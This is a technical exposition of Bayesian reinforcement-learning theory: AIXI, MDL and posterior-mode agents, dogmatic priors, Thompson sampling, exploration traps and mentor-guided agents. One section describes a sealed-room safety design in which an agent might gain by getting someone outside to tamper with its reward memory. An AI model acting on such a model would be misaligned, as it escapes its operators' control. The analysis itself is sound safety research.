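The agent can take an extremely long time to start doing well. In the bound, a weight of 1/1,024 multiplies the shortfall by 1,024. Since the shortfall shrinks only as the cube root of time, making up for that factor takes about a billion times as many steps. The constants can be large too. Hutter's proof relies on random acts reaching every state, and for 20 states, five acts and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, the guaranteed chance of reaching a given state within 19 steps is about 5 in 10³³. Most environments are much easier than this worst case, but an agent can't work out from the theorem alone when it will start doing well.

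Some classes have no self-optimizing policy. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors, and the door locks behind it. In environment A, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the right door leads to nothing. In environment B, the rewards are swapped. A policy that goes left with probability q falls short of the optimum by an expected 1 − q per step in A and q per step in B. These add up to 1, so they can't both go to zero. The mixture agent still has the best average here, but if it goes left and B is true, it never earns anything. The class of all computable environments contains both A and B, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that averages over that class.

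Discounting adds another restriction. The version above is for an agent that knows its lifetime m in advance and plans for all of it, but Hutter also proves a version for an agent with no fixed lifetime. That proof uses the posterior but doesn't require it to approach 1, only to stay away from zero in the true environment, which it does with probability 1.

For ergodic environments, Hutter's construction requires an effective horizon that grows without limit. Weighting a reward at time t in proportion to 1/t² meets this requirement, but geometric discounting doesn't, because its horizon stays the same length. In the betting example, a first bet is worth making only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.99. At γ = 0.9, the mixture agent never bets, even though it lives forever.

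*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still assumes a grain of truth, and *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) still distinguishes a policy that is optimal for the mixture from one that is optimal for the true environment. Hutter's theorem shows that the first kind of policy also becomes optimal for the true environment, but only in the limit and only for classes in which some policy can learn to act optimally whichever environment it is in.

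Some classes now have better rates. Goo and Hong's 1/√K bound on the loss per episode for Thompson sampling also covers a mixture agent that plans for all K episodes, since no policy has a lower average shortfall than the mixture agent. When the run is a hundred times as long, that bound falls to a tenth of its value, while a bound proportional to m^(−1/3) falls only to about a fifth. But their bound applies to the average over the prior, and a bound for any single environment again includes the factor 1/w(μ).

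### The simplest hypothesis not yet refuted

The committing agent in the maze was an MDL agent. It has a list of hypotheses, ordered from simplest to most complex, and works as follows:

1. It takes the first hypothesis on the list that the evidence has not refuted.
2. It follows the policy that is optimal for that hypothesis.
3. When it observes something that the hypothesis gives a probability of zero, it crosses the hypothesis off and returns to step 1.

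In a deterministic world, one wrong prediction refutes a hypothesis, so the agent switches hypotheses only a limited number of times, as in sequence prediction. After the last switch, it receives exactly the rewards its hypothesis predicts.

Those rewards may still be lower than they could be, as they were for the agent that kept pressing the 0.40 button. The maze is easier in this respect because acting on a hypothesis also tests it. If the agent believes that the dispenser is on a particular tile, its best option is to walk to that tile and stay there.

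The strict version of the agent fails when rewards are noisy. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis on the software behind the 2017 paper, tested it with a dispenser that gives a reward only 75 per cent of the time. The first hypothesis placed the dispenser on the agent's starting tile. Each step without a reward multiplies the probability of that hypothesis by about a quarter, so after ten steps it is around a millionth of its original value. Because the probability never reaches zero, the agent stayed in its corner for the whole run. Aslanides notes that it would eventually leave, but only because the computer would round the probability down to zero. With ordinary double-precision numbers, that takes more than 500 steps.

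The usual repair is to count how badly a hypothesis fits as well as how complex it is. The agent picks the hypothesis ν with the smallest value of

K(ν) − λ · Σ log₂ ν(observation)

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, and the sum runs over everything the agent has observed, given its acts. The constant λ sets how much the evidence counts. If λ is 1 and each extra bit of program halves the prior, this is the posterior mode. The strict agent is the limit as λ approaches zero, where only an impossible observation matters.

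Each blank has a probability of 0.25 under the hypothesis that the 75 per cent dispenser is on the agent's tile, so each one adds 2λ bits to that hypothesis's score. If the next hypothesis needs a program six bits longer, the agent moves on after four blanks when λ = 1 and after 31 when λ = 0.1.

The agent will sometimes leave the right tile, since four blanks in a row happen there once in 256 tries. But it then gets blanks on other tiles, which raises those tiles' scores, and it comes back. The first payout permanently rules out every other location.

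Aslanides lists this version as future work. The 2017 paper gives the formula, but its experiments use the strict agent, so the comparison with the mixture agent was in a maze without noise.

### The experiment

The maze was a grid of 10 × 10 tiles, some of them walls. At each step the agent could move in one of four directions or stay where it was, and it saw only which neighbouring tiles were walls. It received −1 for walking over an empty tile, −10 for bumping into a wall and 100 whenever the dispenser gave a reward. In the comparison with the MDL agent, the dispenser gave a reward every time. Both agents knew the layout and how often the dispenser gave a reward, so they only had to learn where it was, and one visit to a tile showed whether it was there.

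| | MDL agent | Mixture agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial belief | Locations in a fixed order, starting at the agent's corner | All locations equally probable |
| Locations considered in planning | 1 | All that remain possible |
| Planning horizon | 6 steps | 6 steps |
| Simulated futures per decision | 600 | 600 |

The MDL agent earned clearly more on average over 50 runs. Both publications plot the scores as curves but don't give a number for the size of the gap.

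The difference in initial beliefs could explain the result on its own. The programs for the different locations all have about the same length, so Aslanides and colleagues couldn't rank them by simplicity. They numbered the tiles row by row instead, which put locations near the start first. The dispenser was in one of those early locations, so this ordering helped the MDL agent, while the mixture agent initially considered the far end of the maze just as likely.

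A simpler search shows how much such a hint can help. A prize is in one of ten boxes, and opening a box lowers the agent's reward by 1. A committing agent opens the boxes in order. An averaging agent that considers all ten equally likely to hold the prize has no reason to prefer any order, so suppose it picks at random.

| Where the prize is | Boxes opened in order | Boxes opened at random, on average |
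|---|---|---|
| Box 2 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Box 9 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Any box with equal probability | 5.5 | 5.5 |

If an experimenter always puts the prize in box 2, the committing agent wins easily because of where the prize is. The averaging agent would do as well if its prior favoured the early boxes. Aslanides similarly argues that, in the maze, a mixture agent whose prior favours simple environments would combine the advantages of both approaches.

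Hutter proves a stronger result, that the mixture agent is Pareto optimal, which means no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. When all locations are equally probable, a policy that earns more than the mixture agent in some locations must also lose at least as much in total in the others. If the MDL agent earns 100 more when the dispenser is near the start, it must earn at least 100 less across the remaining locations. These results are for a mixture agent that plans perfectly, however, and the one in the experiment didn't.

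### What six steps of planning can do

There are 15,625 possible six-step plans with five possible actions at each step, but the agents simulated only 600 futures per decision. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates simulations on promising plans. But the planner did not represent position, so it wasted simulations on plans such as left, right, left, right. The mixture agent also drew a dispenser location at random for each simulation. With up to 100 possible locations at the start, each got about six simulations.

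The MDL agent had a much easier problem, because all 600 simulations used the same location. Planning with one hypothesis also takes less computation, by a factor equal to the number of hypotheses, so the agent could have run many more simulations in the same time. This advantage of committing to one hypothesis doesn't depend on where the dispenser is.

The short horizon also hurt the mixture agent's exploration. Aslanides reports that the agent explored most of the area near the start and then went deeper into the maze, leaving some nearby tiles unchecked. Once the agent has mostly ruled out the tiles within six steps, nearly every plan it can consider has the same value, so it has little basis for choosing among them.

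The paper reports that the mixture agent did worse with the dispenser that always gave a reward than with the one that gave it 75 per cent of the time. A perfect planner would find the reliable dispenser more easily, because one visit to a tile shows whether the dispenser is there. The six-step planner found it harder, because each tile visited without reward dropped to zero probability, which could leave the planner with no nearby tile to aim for. With the unreliable dispenser, visited tiles kept some probability, so the planner still had a target within reach. The MDL agent therefore beat the mixture agent in the setting where the planner hurt the mixture agent most.

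Like the MDL agent, Thompson sampling commits to one location at a time, but it draws that location at random. In the maze with the 75 per cent dispenser, it did much worse than the mixture agent, and in 50 runs it never found the dispenser in the first 50 steps. It often drew a location more than six steps away, beyond its planner's horizon, or spent too long waiting on an empty tile. The MDL agent mostly avoided the first problem because consecutive locations on its list were usually neighbours. The gap between Thompson sampling and the mixture agent narrowed when both had 100 milliseconds per decision and a ten-step horizon. This comparison involved noise and the MDL one didn't, but it suggests that the ordering and the planner mattered more than committing to one location.

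The mixture agent's scores also call for some caution in general. In the thesis, two agents that ignored reward and sought out unpredictable observations earned more reward than the mixture agent in the noisy maze. Aslanides couldn't explain this, and considered a bug possible but unlikely. More than tripling the number of simulations made little difference. Part of the explanation may be that all the runs used the same maze. The mixture agent maximizes its average reward over all possible reward locations, so another agent can earn more when the reward is in a particular one.

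The two publications also report conflicting results for a second hypothesis class, in which each tile can independently be a wall, empty or a dispenser. The mixture agent did considerably worse with this class in the thesis and significantly better in the paper.

The experiment shows that a committing agent that tries hypotheses in a well-chosen order can beat an averaging agent with a flat prior and a weak planner. This matters in practice because every real planner is limited. But the experiment provides almost no evidence about how the two strategies compare under equal conditions. A test of that would have to give both agents the same prior and draw the dispenser's location from that prior on each run. With perfect planning, the linearity argument shows that the MDL agent can at best match the mixture agent. Only an experiment can show how much planning effort the mixture agent needs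 before its advantage appears.

### Choosing a single model on purpose

Using one hypothesis can make safety proofs possible as well as make planning easier. The agent in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) plans with its most probable world model, and a proof about its safety depends on this choice.

At the start of each episode, the agent finds the posterior mode, then follows the best policy under that model until the episode ends. On its own, such an agent would never test its model, so Cohen and colleagues add a human mentor who sometimes chooses the acts for a whole episode. The probability that the mentor takes over is proportional to the information the agent expects to gain from watching, up to a maximum of 1. Because the agent starts with finite uncertainty, it can gain only a finite amount of information, so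 it calls on the mentor less and less.

They prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much per episode as the mentor would, provided that the true environment and the mentor's true policy both have a prior above zero. The argument has three parts:

1. The model's predictions about the agent's own policy become accurate. This follows from Hutter's 2009 theorem that the posterior mode comes to predict as well as the truth.
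2. Its predictions about the mentor's policy become accurate too. If the model and the truth disagreed about what would follow the mentor's acts, the agent would expect to learn something by watching, so it would keep calling on the mentor.
3. The agent picks the policy with the highest value under the model, so its own policy looks at least as good as the mentor's. Since both estimates are accurate in the end, it really is at least as good.

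The guarantee only covers the agent's performance relative to the mentor's. If the mentor always presses a button and never pulls a lever next to it that gives more reward, the agent may never learn about the lever.

The choice of a single model matters for the safety result. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room, where an operator types in its rewards, and the episode ends before the door opens. Nothing the agent causes outside can affect the current episode's rewards, so it has no reason to influence the outside world if it believes this. In one model, the reward is the number the operator types, and in another, it is whatever the computer's memory ends up containing. Both predict the same observations as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. Under the second model, the agent might gain by getting someone outside to change the memory later.

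The evidence may never distinguish these models, so the agent has to rely on its prior to separate them. Cohen and colleagues multiply a model's prior by a constant β < 1 for each unit of memory the model uses during an episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model with a link through the outside world needs more memory than the true environment. Under this assumption, the probability that the agent eventually uses only models without such a link approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

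This is enough because the agent's plan depends only on the selected model. A mixture agent would keep giving the other models some weight, and even a tiny weight can change which plan it chooses. Two plans that differ only in their effects outside the room have the same value under every model without the link, so the mixture agent's choice between them would depend on the remaining models.

The protection also makes the agent slow to recognize the true environment when that environment needs a larger model. With β = 0.001, a model that needs ten more units of memory than another starts out 10³⁰ times less probable, and it takes about 100 bits of evidence to make up the difference. Until the agent has that evidence, it will plan with a wrong model, and it won't hedge against the alternatives as a mixture agent would.

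The memory assumption also has little support so far. Cohen and colleagues compared ten simulated control tasks and found that the smallest successful networks tended to be larger for larger tasks, which they present as preliminary evidence. Both of their main theorems describe behavior in the limit, so before then an agent could still suffer heavy losses or act on a model with the unwanted link.

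## Traps and priors that stop the averaging agent from learning

The self-optimizing theorem applies only to classes in which some policy can learn to act optimally in every environment. The largest class that theorists usually consider contains every environment that a computer program can simulate, and no policy can learn to act optimally in all of them. Marcus Hutter defined the mixture agent for this class in 2000 and named it AIXI. Its prior weight for an environment halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that simulates that environment. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it to study what averaging could achieve with unlimited computation.

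Like any mixture agent, AIXI is optimal only on average over its prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough. In some environments it stops too soon and never learns that it did.

### When another try is not worth it

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI does not learn to act optimally in every computable environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) starts from this result. No matter how long an agent has gone without trying an action, there is a computable environment that fits everything it has seen and in which that action has just become the best one. An agent that has stopped trying the action will miss the change.

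*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example small enough to solve. A safe act always yields a reward of 0.5. A risky act yields 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the risky act always yielding 0, and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to its starting to yield 1 at step i, counting from 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

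The agent loses 0.5 on a failed try. A successful try gains it 0.5 at every step from then on, which is worth 5 after discounting. The agent should therefore try only if the chance that the risky act will now succeed is above 0.5/5.5, or 1/11. After a failed try at step s, this chance rises over time but always stays below 1/(s+3), so the agent never tries again after failing at step 8 or later.

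With the best possible timing, the mixture agent tries the risky act at steps 1, 7 and 106. If all three tries fail, it never tries again. If the act starts to give a reward of 1 at step 107 or later, the agent never finds out and gets 0.5 forever. Stopping was still right on average, because the agent gave this case a prior probability of only 1 in 216.

### A prior that the agent never tests

Leike and Hutter show that a badly chosen prior can stop the agent from trying an alternative even once. They call such a prior dogmatic because it makes the agent follow an arbitrary policy: the agent expects a bad outcome if it deviates.

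Their theorem starts with any computable policy π, any mixture ξ over all computable environments, and any number ε above zero. There is then another such mixture, ξ′, with the following property. After every history h in which the agent has followed π so far, the act that π prescribes is the only optimal act under ξ′, provided that

V(π, ξ | h) > ε

The condition is that the agent still expects more than ε from continuing with π. Below that level, it has so little to lose that it may try something else.

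The proof adds to the mixture an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. This environment gets a weight of 1/(1+ε), and ξ gets ε/(1+ε). While the agent follows π, both assign the same probabilities to observations, so Bayes' rule leaves the two weights unchanged. A deviation earns nothing in the added environment and at most 1 under ξ, so its value is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε.

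Suppose that an agent has a red button and a blue button, and π is "always press red". Red pays 0.1 each time. With ε = 0.05, the weights are 20/21 and 1/21. To give blue the best possible chance, suppose that there are only two hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Always press red | Press blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 20/21 | 0.1 | 0 forever |
| Bonus | 1/21 | 0.1 | 1 forever |

Pressing blue is worth 1/21, or about 0.048, on average, so the mixture agent presses red forever, even if the true reward for blue is 1. A longer horizon doesn't change this, because both the disaster and the bonus are permanent. If the reward for red were only 0.04, the agent would press blue. The posterior-mode agent also presses red, because it acts on the disaster hypothesis, so committing to the most probable hypothesis doesn't solve the problem.

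The same prior would do little harm to a passive predictor. It reduces the weight of every ordinary hypothesis by a factor of 21, which adds at most log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits, to the predictor's total logarithmic loss. The predictor sees every symbol, so evidence can outweigh the bias, but the acting agent avoids the only evidence that could correct it.

Prediction errors can become just as hard to correct when the predictions are actions that earn rewards. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that gets 1 for every correct bit and has a dogmatic prior in favour of a policy π that gets every third bit right. The agent earns an average of 1/3, less than the 1/2 it would get by guessing at random. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this, because whenever π predicts a bit that the agent expects to be wrong, following π is worth almost nothing and the condition in the theorem fails.

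The agent's beliefs about its own policy are still accurate, as in the earlier results on prediction along the agent's own path. With the two buttons, it predicts 0.1 from red and gets 0.1. It estimates blue at 0.048. If the bonus hypothesis is true, blue's value is 1, and the error never shrinks because the data come only from red and so constrain only predictions about red.

Such priors may seem contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that a sensible designer should avoid them, but it is hard to say which priors are acceptable. A program's length depends on the programming language, and in some languages the disaster environment has a very short program. One could require that a short program translate the chosen language into a standard one, but then which priors are acceptable depends on the choice of standard. Leike and Hutter describe an earlier attempt to derive a natural choice of language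 from how easily each language simulates the others, which failed because the calculation has no solution.

### Heaven and hell

A better prior can fix the two-button problem if blue is good. In other cases, no prior or learning rule can help. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a pair of environments like the two doors that lock behind the agent. In the first, the agent gets a reward of 1 each time it takes act a, but if it ever takes act b, it gets 0 forever after. In the second, the two acts are swapped.

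As with the doors, every algorithm's total shortfall, or regret, grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two environments. A class of environments is learnable if some algorithm's regret grows more slowly than that in every environment in the class, so this pair is unlearnable. The failure is due to the class rather than to averaging.

Whether there is a trap also depends on whether the uncertainty is treated as chance or as ignorance of which environment the agent is in. Suppose one act leads to a reward of 1 forever with probability 0.8, another does so independently with probability 0.5, and each otherwise leads to 0 forever. If chance decides the outcome after the agent acts, the best possible average is 0.8, and the mixture agent achieves it, so it has no regret. If the outcomes were already fixed but unknown, an agent that knew them would average 0.9, so the mixture agent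 has regret even though it chooses the same act and gets the same rewards as in the first case.

Such environments also undermine the previous case's result that the mixture agent is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any two different policies, the class contains an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that makes the first policy's choice where the two first differ, and 0 forever to an agent that makes the second's. So no policy can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. For an agent with a finite lifetime, they also construct a prior under which all policies are equally good.

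### Committing for a whole effective horizon

Because AIXI's optimality depends heavily on its prior, theorists have looked for a standard that doesn't. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the value of its policy approaches that of the best policy available from its current position. The strong version requires the gap between the two values to go to zero with probability 1. The weak version requires the average of the gap over time to go to zero. A third version, called optimality in mean, requires the expected gap to go to zero.

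Three kinds of agent meet some version of this standard by committing to one hypothesis or one purpose for a time. The table shows what starts a commitment and what happens with the two buttons when the discount factor is 0.9, which gives an effective horizon of 29 steps.

| Agent | What starts a commitment | If blue pays 1 | If blue is a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture agent | Nothing | 0.1 forever | 0.1 forever |
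| Thompson sampling | The end of the last horizon | 1 after about 580 steps | 0 after about 580 steps |
| BayesExp | Enough expected information | 1 from step 4 | 0 from step 4 |
| Optimistic agent | A refuted hypothesis | 1 from step 1 | 0 from step 1 |

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version of Thompson sampling in which the agent draws a hypothesis, follows the best policy for it for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The hypotheses' probabilities affect only which one the agent draws. In the two-button example, the agent draws the bonus hypothesis with probability 1/21, so it presses red for an average of 20 horizons, or 580 steps, before it tries blue.

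Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment. Let μ be the true environment, ρ the hypothesis drawn, and π_μ and π_ρ their optimal policies. After enough time, with high probability,

V(π_μ, μ) ≈ V(π_μ, ρ) ≤ V(π_ρ, ρ) ≈ V(π_ρ, μ)

The inequality holds because π_ρ is the best policy in ρ. The approximations hold because any hypothesis that keeps some weight has a chance of being drawn each time. The agent therefore keeps trying both policies, and a hypothesis that mispredicted their results would lose its weight. So the policy the agent follows is almost as good in the true environment as the best one. The agent doesn't need to identify μ, since hypotheses that make the same predictions about these policies can all keep their weight.

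A Thompson sampler has to act on each hypothesis it draws for more than one step. If it draws a new one at every step, it can wander back and forth in a corridor, as in the earlier example with a reward at one end. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues state in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that, in general, an agent must explore infinitely often, each time for a full effective horizon. Shorter trials could miss any plan whose reward comes only at the end of the horizon.

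Asymptotic optimality concerns the value the agent can still get, so it ignores what the agent lost through earlier mistakes. To bound regret, Leike and colleagues add a recoverability condition. It compares an agent that always acts optimally with one that behaves as badly as possible until time t and then switches to the optimal policy. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from time t onward goes to zero as t grows. Under this condition and mild assumptions about discounting, Thompson sampling's regret per step goes to zero.

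Recoverability is a demanding condition under geometric discounting because the horizon stays the same length, so recovery has to get ever faster. Leike and colleagues suggest weighting a reward at time t by e^(−√t)/√t instead, which makes the horizon grow roughly as the square root of the agent's age. Any environment with finitely many states is then recoverable if the agent can always get from any state to any other, apart from states it leaves for good under every policy. The theorem gives no rate, so it doesn't show how long the agent will take to do well.

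Thompson sampling can also do much worse than averaging. In another example from Leike and colleagues, one lever always gives a reward slightly below 1, and one of n other levers gives exactly 1 while the rest give nothing. With n = 100 and a known reward of 0.99, the mixture agent pulls the known lever for 100 rounds and loses 1 in total compared with an agent that knows the best lever. Under each hypothesis a different lever is best, so the Thompson sampler tries them one after another and loses about 50. The mixture agent never learns which lever is best, but it would lose far more reward by searching than it could gain by finding that lever.

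BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, calculates the most information it could expect to gain by exploring over the next horizon. If this is above a threshold, it explores for the whole horizon and ignores reward. Otherwise it maximizes expected reward under the mixture, as a mixture agent does. The threshold falls over time, so the agent eventually investigates even small uncertainties.

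With the two buttons, the agent has 0.28 bits of uncertainty, and one press of blue removes all of it. If the threshold at step t were 1/t bits, BayesExp would press blue at step 4, when the threshold first drops below 0.28. Its exploratory periods become rarer as less remains to be learned, as do the sealed-room agent's calls on its mentor. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. A related agent, Inq, is more likely to explore the more information it expects to gain, and it is strongly asymptotically optimal under geometric discounting.

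Unlike Thompson sampling, BayesExp also learns about acts that no optimal policy would use. This is wasteful, because it explores even regions that it knows to be poor. Leike and Hutter add that it must take acts that it believes are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proposed optimistic agents in 2012. Such an agent considers all hypotheses that the evidence has not refuted, picks the one under which it could get the highest reward, and follows the optimal policy for that hypothesis until an observation refutes it. The choice does not depend on how probable each remaining hypothesis is.

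For a finite class of N deterministic environments, a short argument limits how often this agent acts badly. Choose a tolerance ε and let H be the number of steps after which the remaining discounted reward is at most ε. If the chosen hypothesis predicts correctly for the next H steps, the agent gets at least what the hypothesis promised, minus ε. This was at least as much as the true environment offers, so the agent is within ε of optimal. It can fall further short only during the H steps before a refutation, and there are at most N − 1 refutations. The number of bad steps is therefore at most

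(N − 1) · H

With 1,024 environments, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.05, the bound is 1,023 × 29, or 29,667 steps, and a dogmatic prior does not change it. The first factor is the bound for following one rule at a time in sequence prediction, and the second is the effective horizon.

The posterior-mode agent can also learn to act well if it sometimes explores when its hypothesis gives it no reason to. Leike and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Lattimore and Hutter that an agent that follows the simplest hypothesis consistent with its observations, but also makes bursts of random moves, is weakly asymptotically optimal in countable classes of deterministic environments.

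Optimism and Thompson sampling can miss useful information that an averaging agent would seek. Suppose one of two levers is good, and a third act pays nothing but reveals which one. No hypothesis ranks the third act first, so optimism and Thompson sampling never choose it. The averaging agent chooses it if the information is worth a round's reward. Leike and colleagues describe a less artificial case where the levers' payouts are related and the most efficient way to explore uses levers the agent already knows are inferior.

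### Universal agents that explore at random

Recent work still adds an exploration component. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends Thompson sampling as a remedy for bad priors. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use a simpler method of exploration. Their agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment and directly predicts the total reward that will follow each possible act. It averages over many predictors of this total, weighted by how well they have done, and usually takes the act with the highest prediction. With a small constant probability, it acts at random instead.

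Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, the gap between AIQI's policy and the best one eventually stays below any tolerance ε chosen in advance. AIXI has no such guarantee because it never acts at random, and a 2011 theorem shows that such an agent cannot guarantee a gap below 1/4 in every computable environment. AIQI's predictors must include one that is right about the agent's future rewards, which depend on the agent's own predictions. Kim and Lee cite a known construction that meets this requirement.

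For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem allows random acts at most once in 1,000 steps. At that rate, an agent with two available acts takes the one it considers worse once in 2,000 steps, and does so ten times in a row about once in 10³³ attempts. If a better plan requires ten acts that all look bad at first, the agent will find it eventually, but the proof gives no useful limit on how long that takes. A Thompson sampler that draws the right hypothesis carries out all ten acts in a row.

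Kim and Lee prove that AIQI, unlike AIXI, is not self-optimizing in Hutter's sense when another policy supplies the data. This is because AIQI learns how good each act is when that policy chooses the later acts, which may be a poor guide to how good the act would be if the best policy chose them.

### Language models that sample a hypothesis

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, built a Thompson sampler out of three calls to a language model. The first keeps a written description of what the agent knows and how uncertain it is. The second writes one hypothesis that fits the description. For a whole episode, the third chooses the actions that would be best if this hypothesis were true. The first call then revises the description. They used GPT-4o, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all long since superseded.

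On a combination lock with 720 possible codes and eight attempts, and on the word game Wordle, this agent did better than three other designs for language-model agents, though none of its instructions told it to explore. It did less well when its actions had random outcomes. In one task, the agent had to swim up a short river to reach a reward of 1, and attempts to move upstream succeeded 35 per cent of the time. One rival design gave up after failed attempts and settled for a reward of 0.005 at the starting point, much as the dogmatic agent settles for red. The sampler also failed when it used GPT-4o. It matched ordinary Thompson sampling when it used o1-mini, but failed again on a longer river.

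Arumugam and Griffiths tested the agent on a problem with five levers. At ordinary settings for the randomness of the model's output, the hypotheses it drew often favoured whichever lever had given the best rewards so far, so the agent behaved more like a posterior-mode agent than a Thompson sampler. Raising the randomness made it explore more, and it did better than the ordinary algorithm over 100 rounds, although they ran it only 20 times.

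In a customer-service task, GPT-4o wrote the initial list of possible faults and sometimes left out the true one. With these lists, the agent had no clear lead over the other designs. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the list included the true fault, without marking it, the agent did far better than the others.

The method has spread to other designs. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) presents it as a template, and *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) likens it to choosing among instructions when training robots. In Arumugam and Griffiths's tasks, an agent that acts on a wrong hypothesis loses an attempt or an episode and can then try another hypothesis.

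### When exploring is fatal

In the two-button example, acting on a wrong hypothesis can leave the agent with 0 forever. The Thompson sampler is certain to press blue eventually, so by its own beliefs it has a 95 per cent chance of this outcome. Discounting hides the risk because the disaster is usually far away, so the sampler's expected value at the start is 0.097, only slightly less than the mixture agent's 0.1. The sampler is also asymptotically optimal after the disaster, since every action is then equally bad.

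Cohen and colleagues turn this into a general objection to asymptotic optimality. They assume that rewards in the true environment never stay close to their maximum permanently, and prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. An event remains accessible if a situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least a certain probability. When the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated", their term for losing the ability to cause its own destruction.

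The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that the agent carried out some plan only finitely often. Some computable environment fits everything the agent has seen but would pay the maximum reward forever after one more try. An agent that must become optimal in that environment too can't stop trying the plan, so it tries every plan infinitely often.
2. If destruction stays accessible, one of these plans destroys the agent with at least some fixed probability each time. With a probability of 1 per cent, the agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500 tries.

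A similar theorem covers weak asymptotic optimality, for situations that recur with a positive frequency. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in this sense, even in environments where near-maximal rewards are possible. Cohen and colleagues conclude that AIXI's decision to stop exploring looks reasonable. These results are a strong argument against asymptotic optimality as a standard, but they don't justify the dogmatic prior, which makes the agent give up a large reward because of a danger for which it has no evidence.

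Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor explore. Like the sealed-room agent, Mentee defers to its mentor in order to learn by watching, and it has similar guarantees if the effective horizon is bounded. Unlike that agent, it averages over its hypotheses and needs no episodes, so it considers what it would learn by watching for one step, two steps and so on.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10 × 10 maze with dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three times in four and traps that gave a penalty of 30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The mentor's knowledge gave Mentee a large advantage,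 so the test shows that deferring can work, but not that Mentee learns better from the same information. When Mentee acts on its own, it can still enter a trap if its beliefs about an untried action are wrong.

Kosoy's algorithm also relies on an advisor, but it checks every act. It draws a hypothesis as in Thompson sampling and follows the corresponding policy for a fixed period. It takes each act only if the advisor might take that act under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, the advisor acts instead. The algorithm drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, so that an extremely unlikely danger can't block an act forever.

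In the two-button example, the agent would never press blue while the disaster hypothesis remained possible. If blue were safe and the advisor pressed it one time in ten, the first press would refute the disaster hypothesis. If the advisor instead pressed red 29 times in a row, the agent could learn from that without pressing blue, and the odds against the bonus hypothesis would rise from 20 to 1 to about 425 to 1.

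For this to work, the advisor must never enter a trap and must take an optimal action with some minimum probability in every state. Kosoy then proves a bound on regret relative to the best policy from the start, so the full loss from falling into a trap would count. The bound on average regret per step shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Making the horizon 10,000 times as long cuts this bound to a tenth, while the bound on the number of times the agent defers grows only tenfold.

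The theorem covers a finite number N of hypotheses, each with finitely many states that the agent can observe. The bound grows at least as fast as N^1.5, which is over 31,000 for 1,000 hypotheses, so it is informative only for extremely long horizons. But the hypotheses may include heaven and hell, because the advisor supplies the evidence that no agent could safely collect alone.

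## A seller who does not know the demand curve

An agent can stop learning even when its mistakes are small and it can reverse every choice. Suppose a seller sets a price each week and sees how many units it sells. It assigns probability one half to each of two demand curves. On the steep curve, expected sales at price p are 10 − p, and on the flat curve they are 5 − 0.2p, or zero where these formulas go negative. Actual sales are expected sales plus random noise, which has the same distribution under both curves and a standard deviation of 1. The goods cost nothing to make, so the seller wants the highest revenue.

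### The best price on average teaches nothing

Frozen-belief averaging uses the average of the two curves, 7.5 − 0.6p. Average revenue is then 7.5p − 0.6p², which is highest at p = 7.5/1.2 = 6.25.

| Price | Sales, steep curve | Sales, flat curve | Revenue, steep curve | Revenue, flat curve | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 25 | 20 | 22.50 |
| 6.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 23.44 | 23.44 | 23.44 |
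| 12.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 31.25 | 15.63 |

At a price of 6.25, both curves predict sales of 3.75. Any sales figure is equally probable under both, so Bayes' rule leaves the seller's belief at one half, and the seller charges 6.25 every week forever. This loses 6.25 per cent of the best possible revenue if the steep curve is true, and 25 per cent if the flat curve is true.

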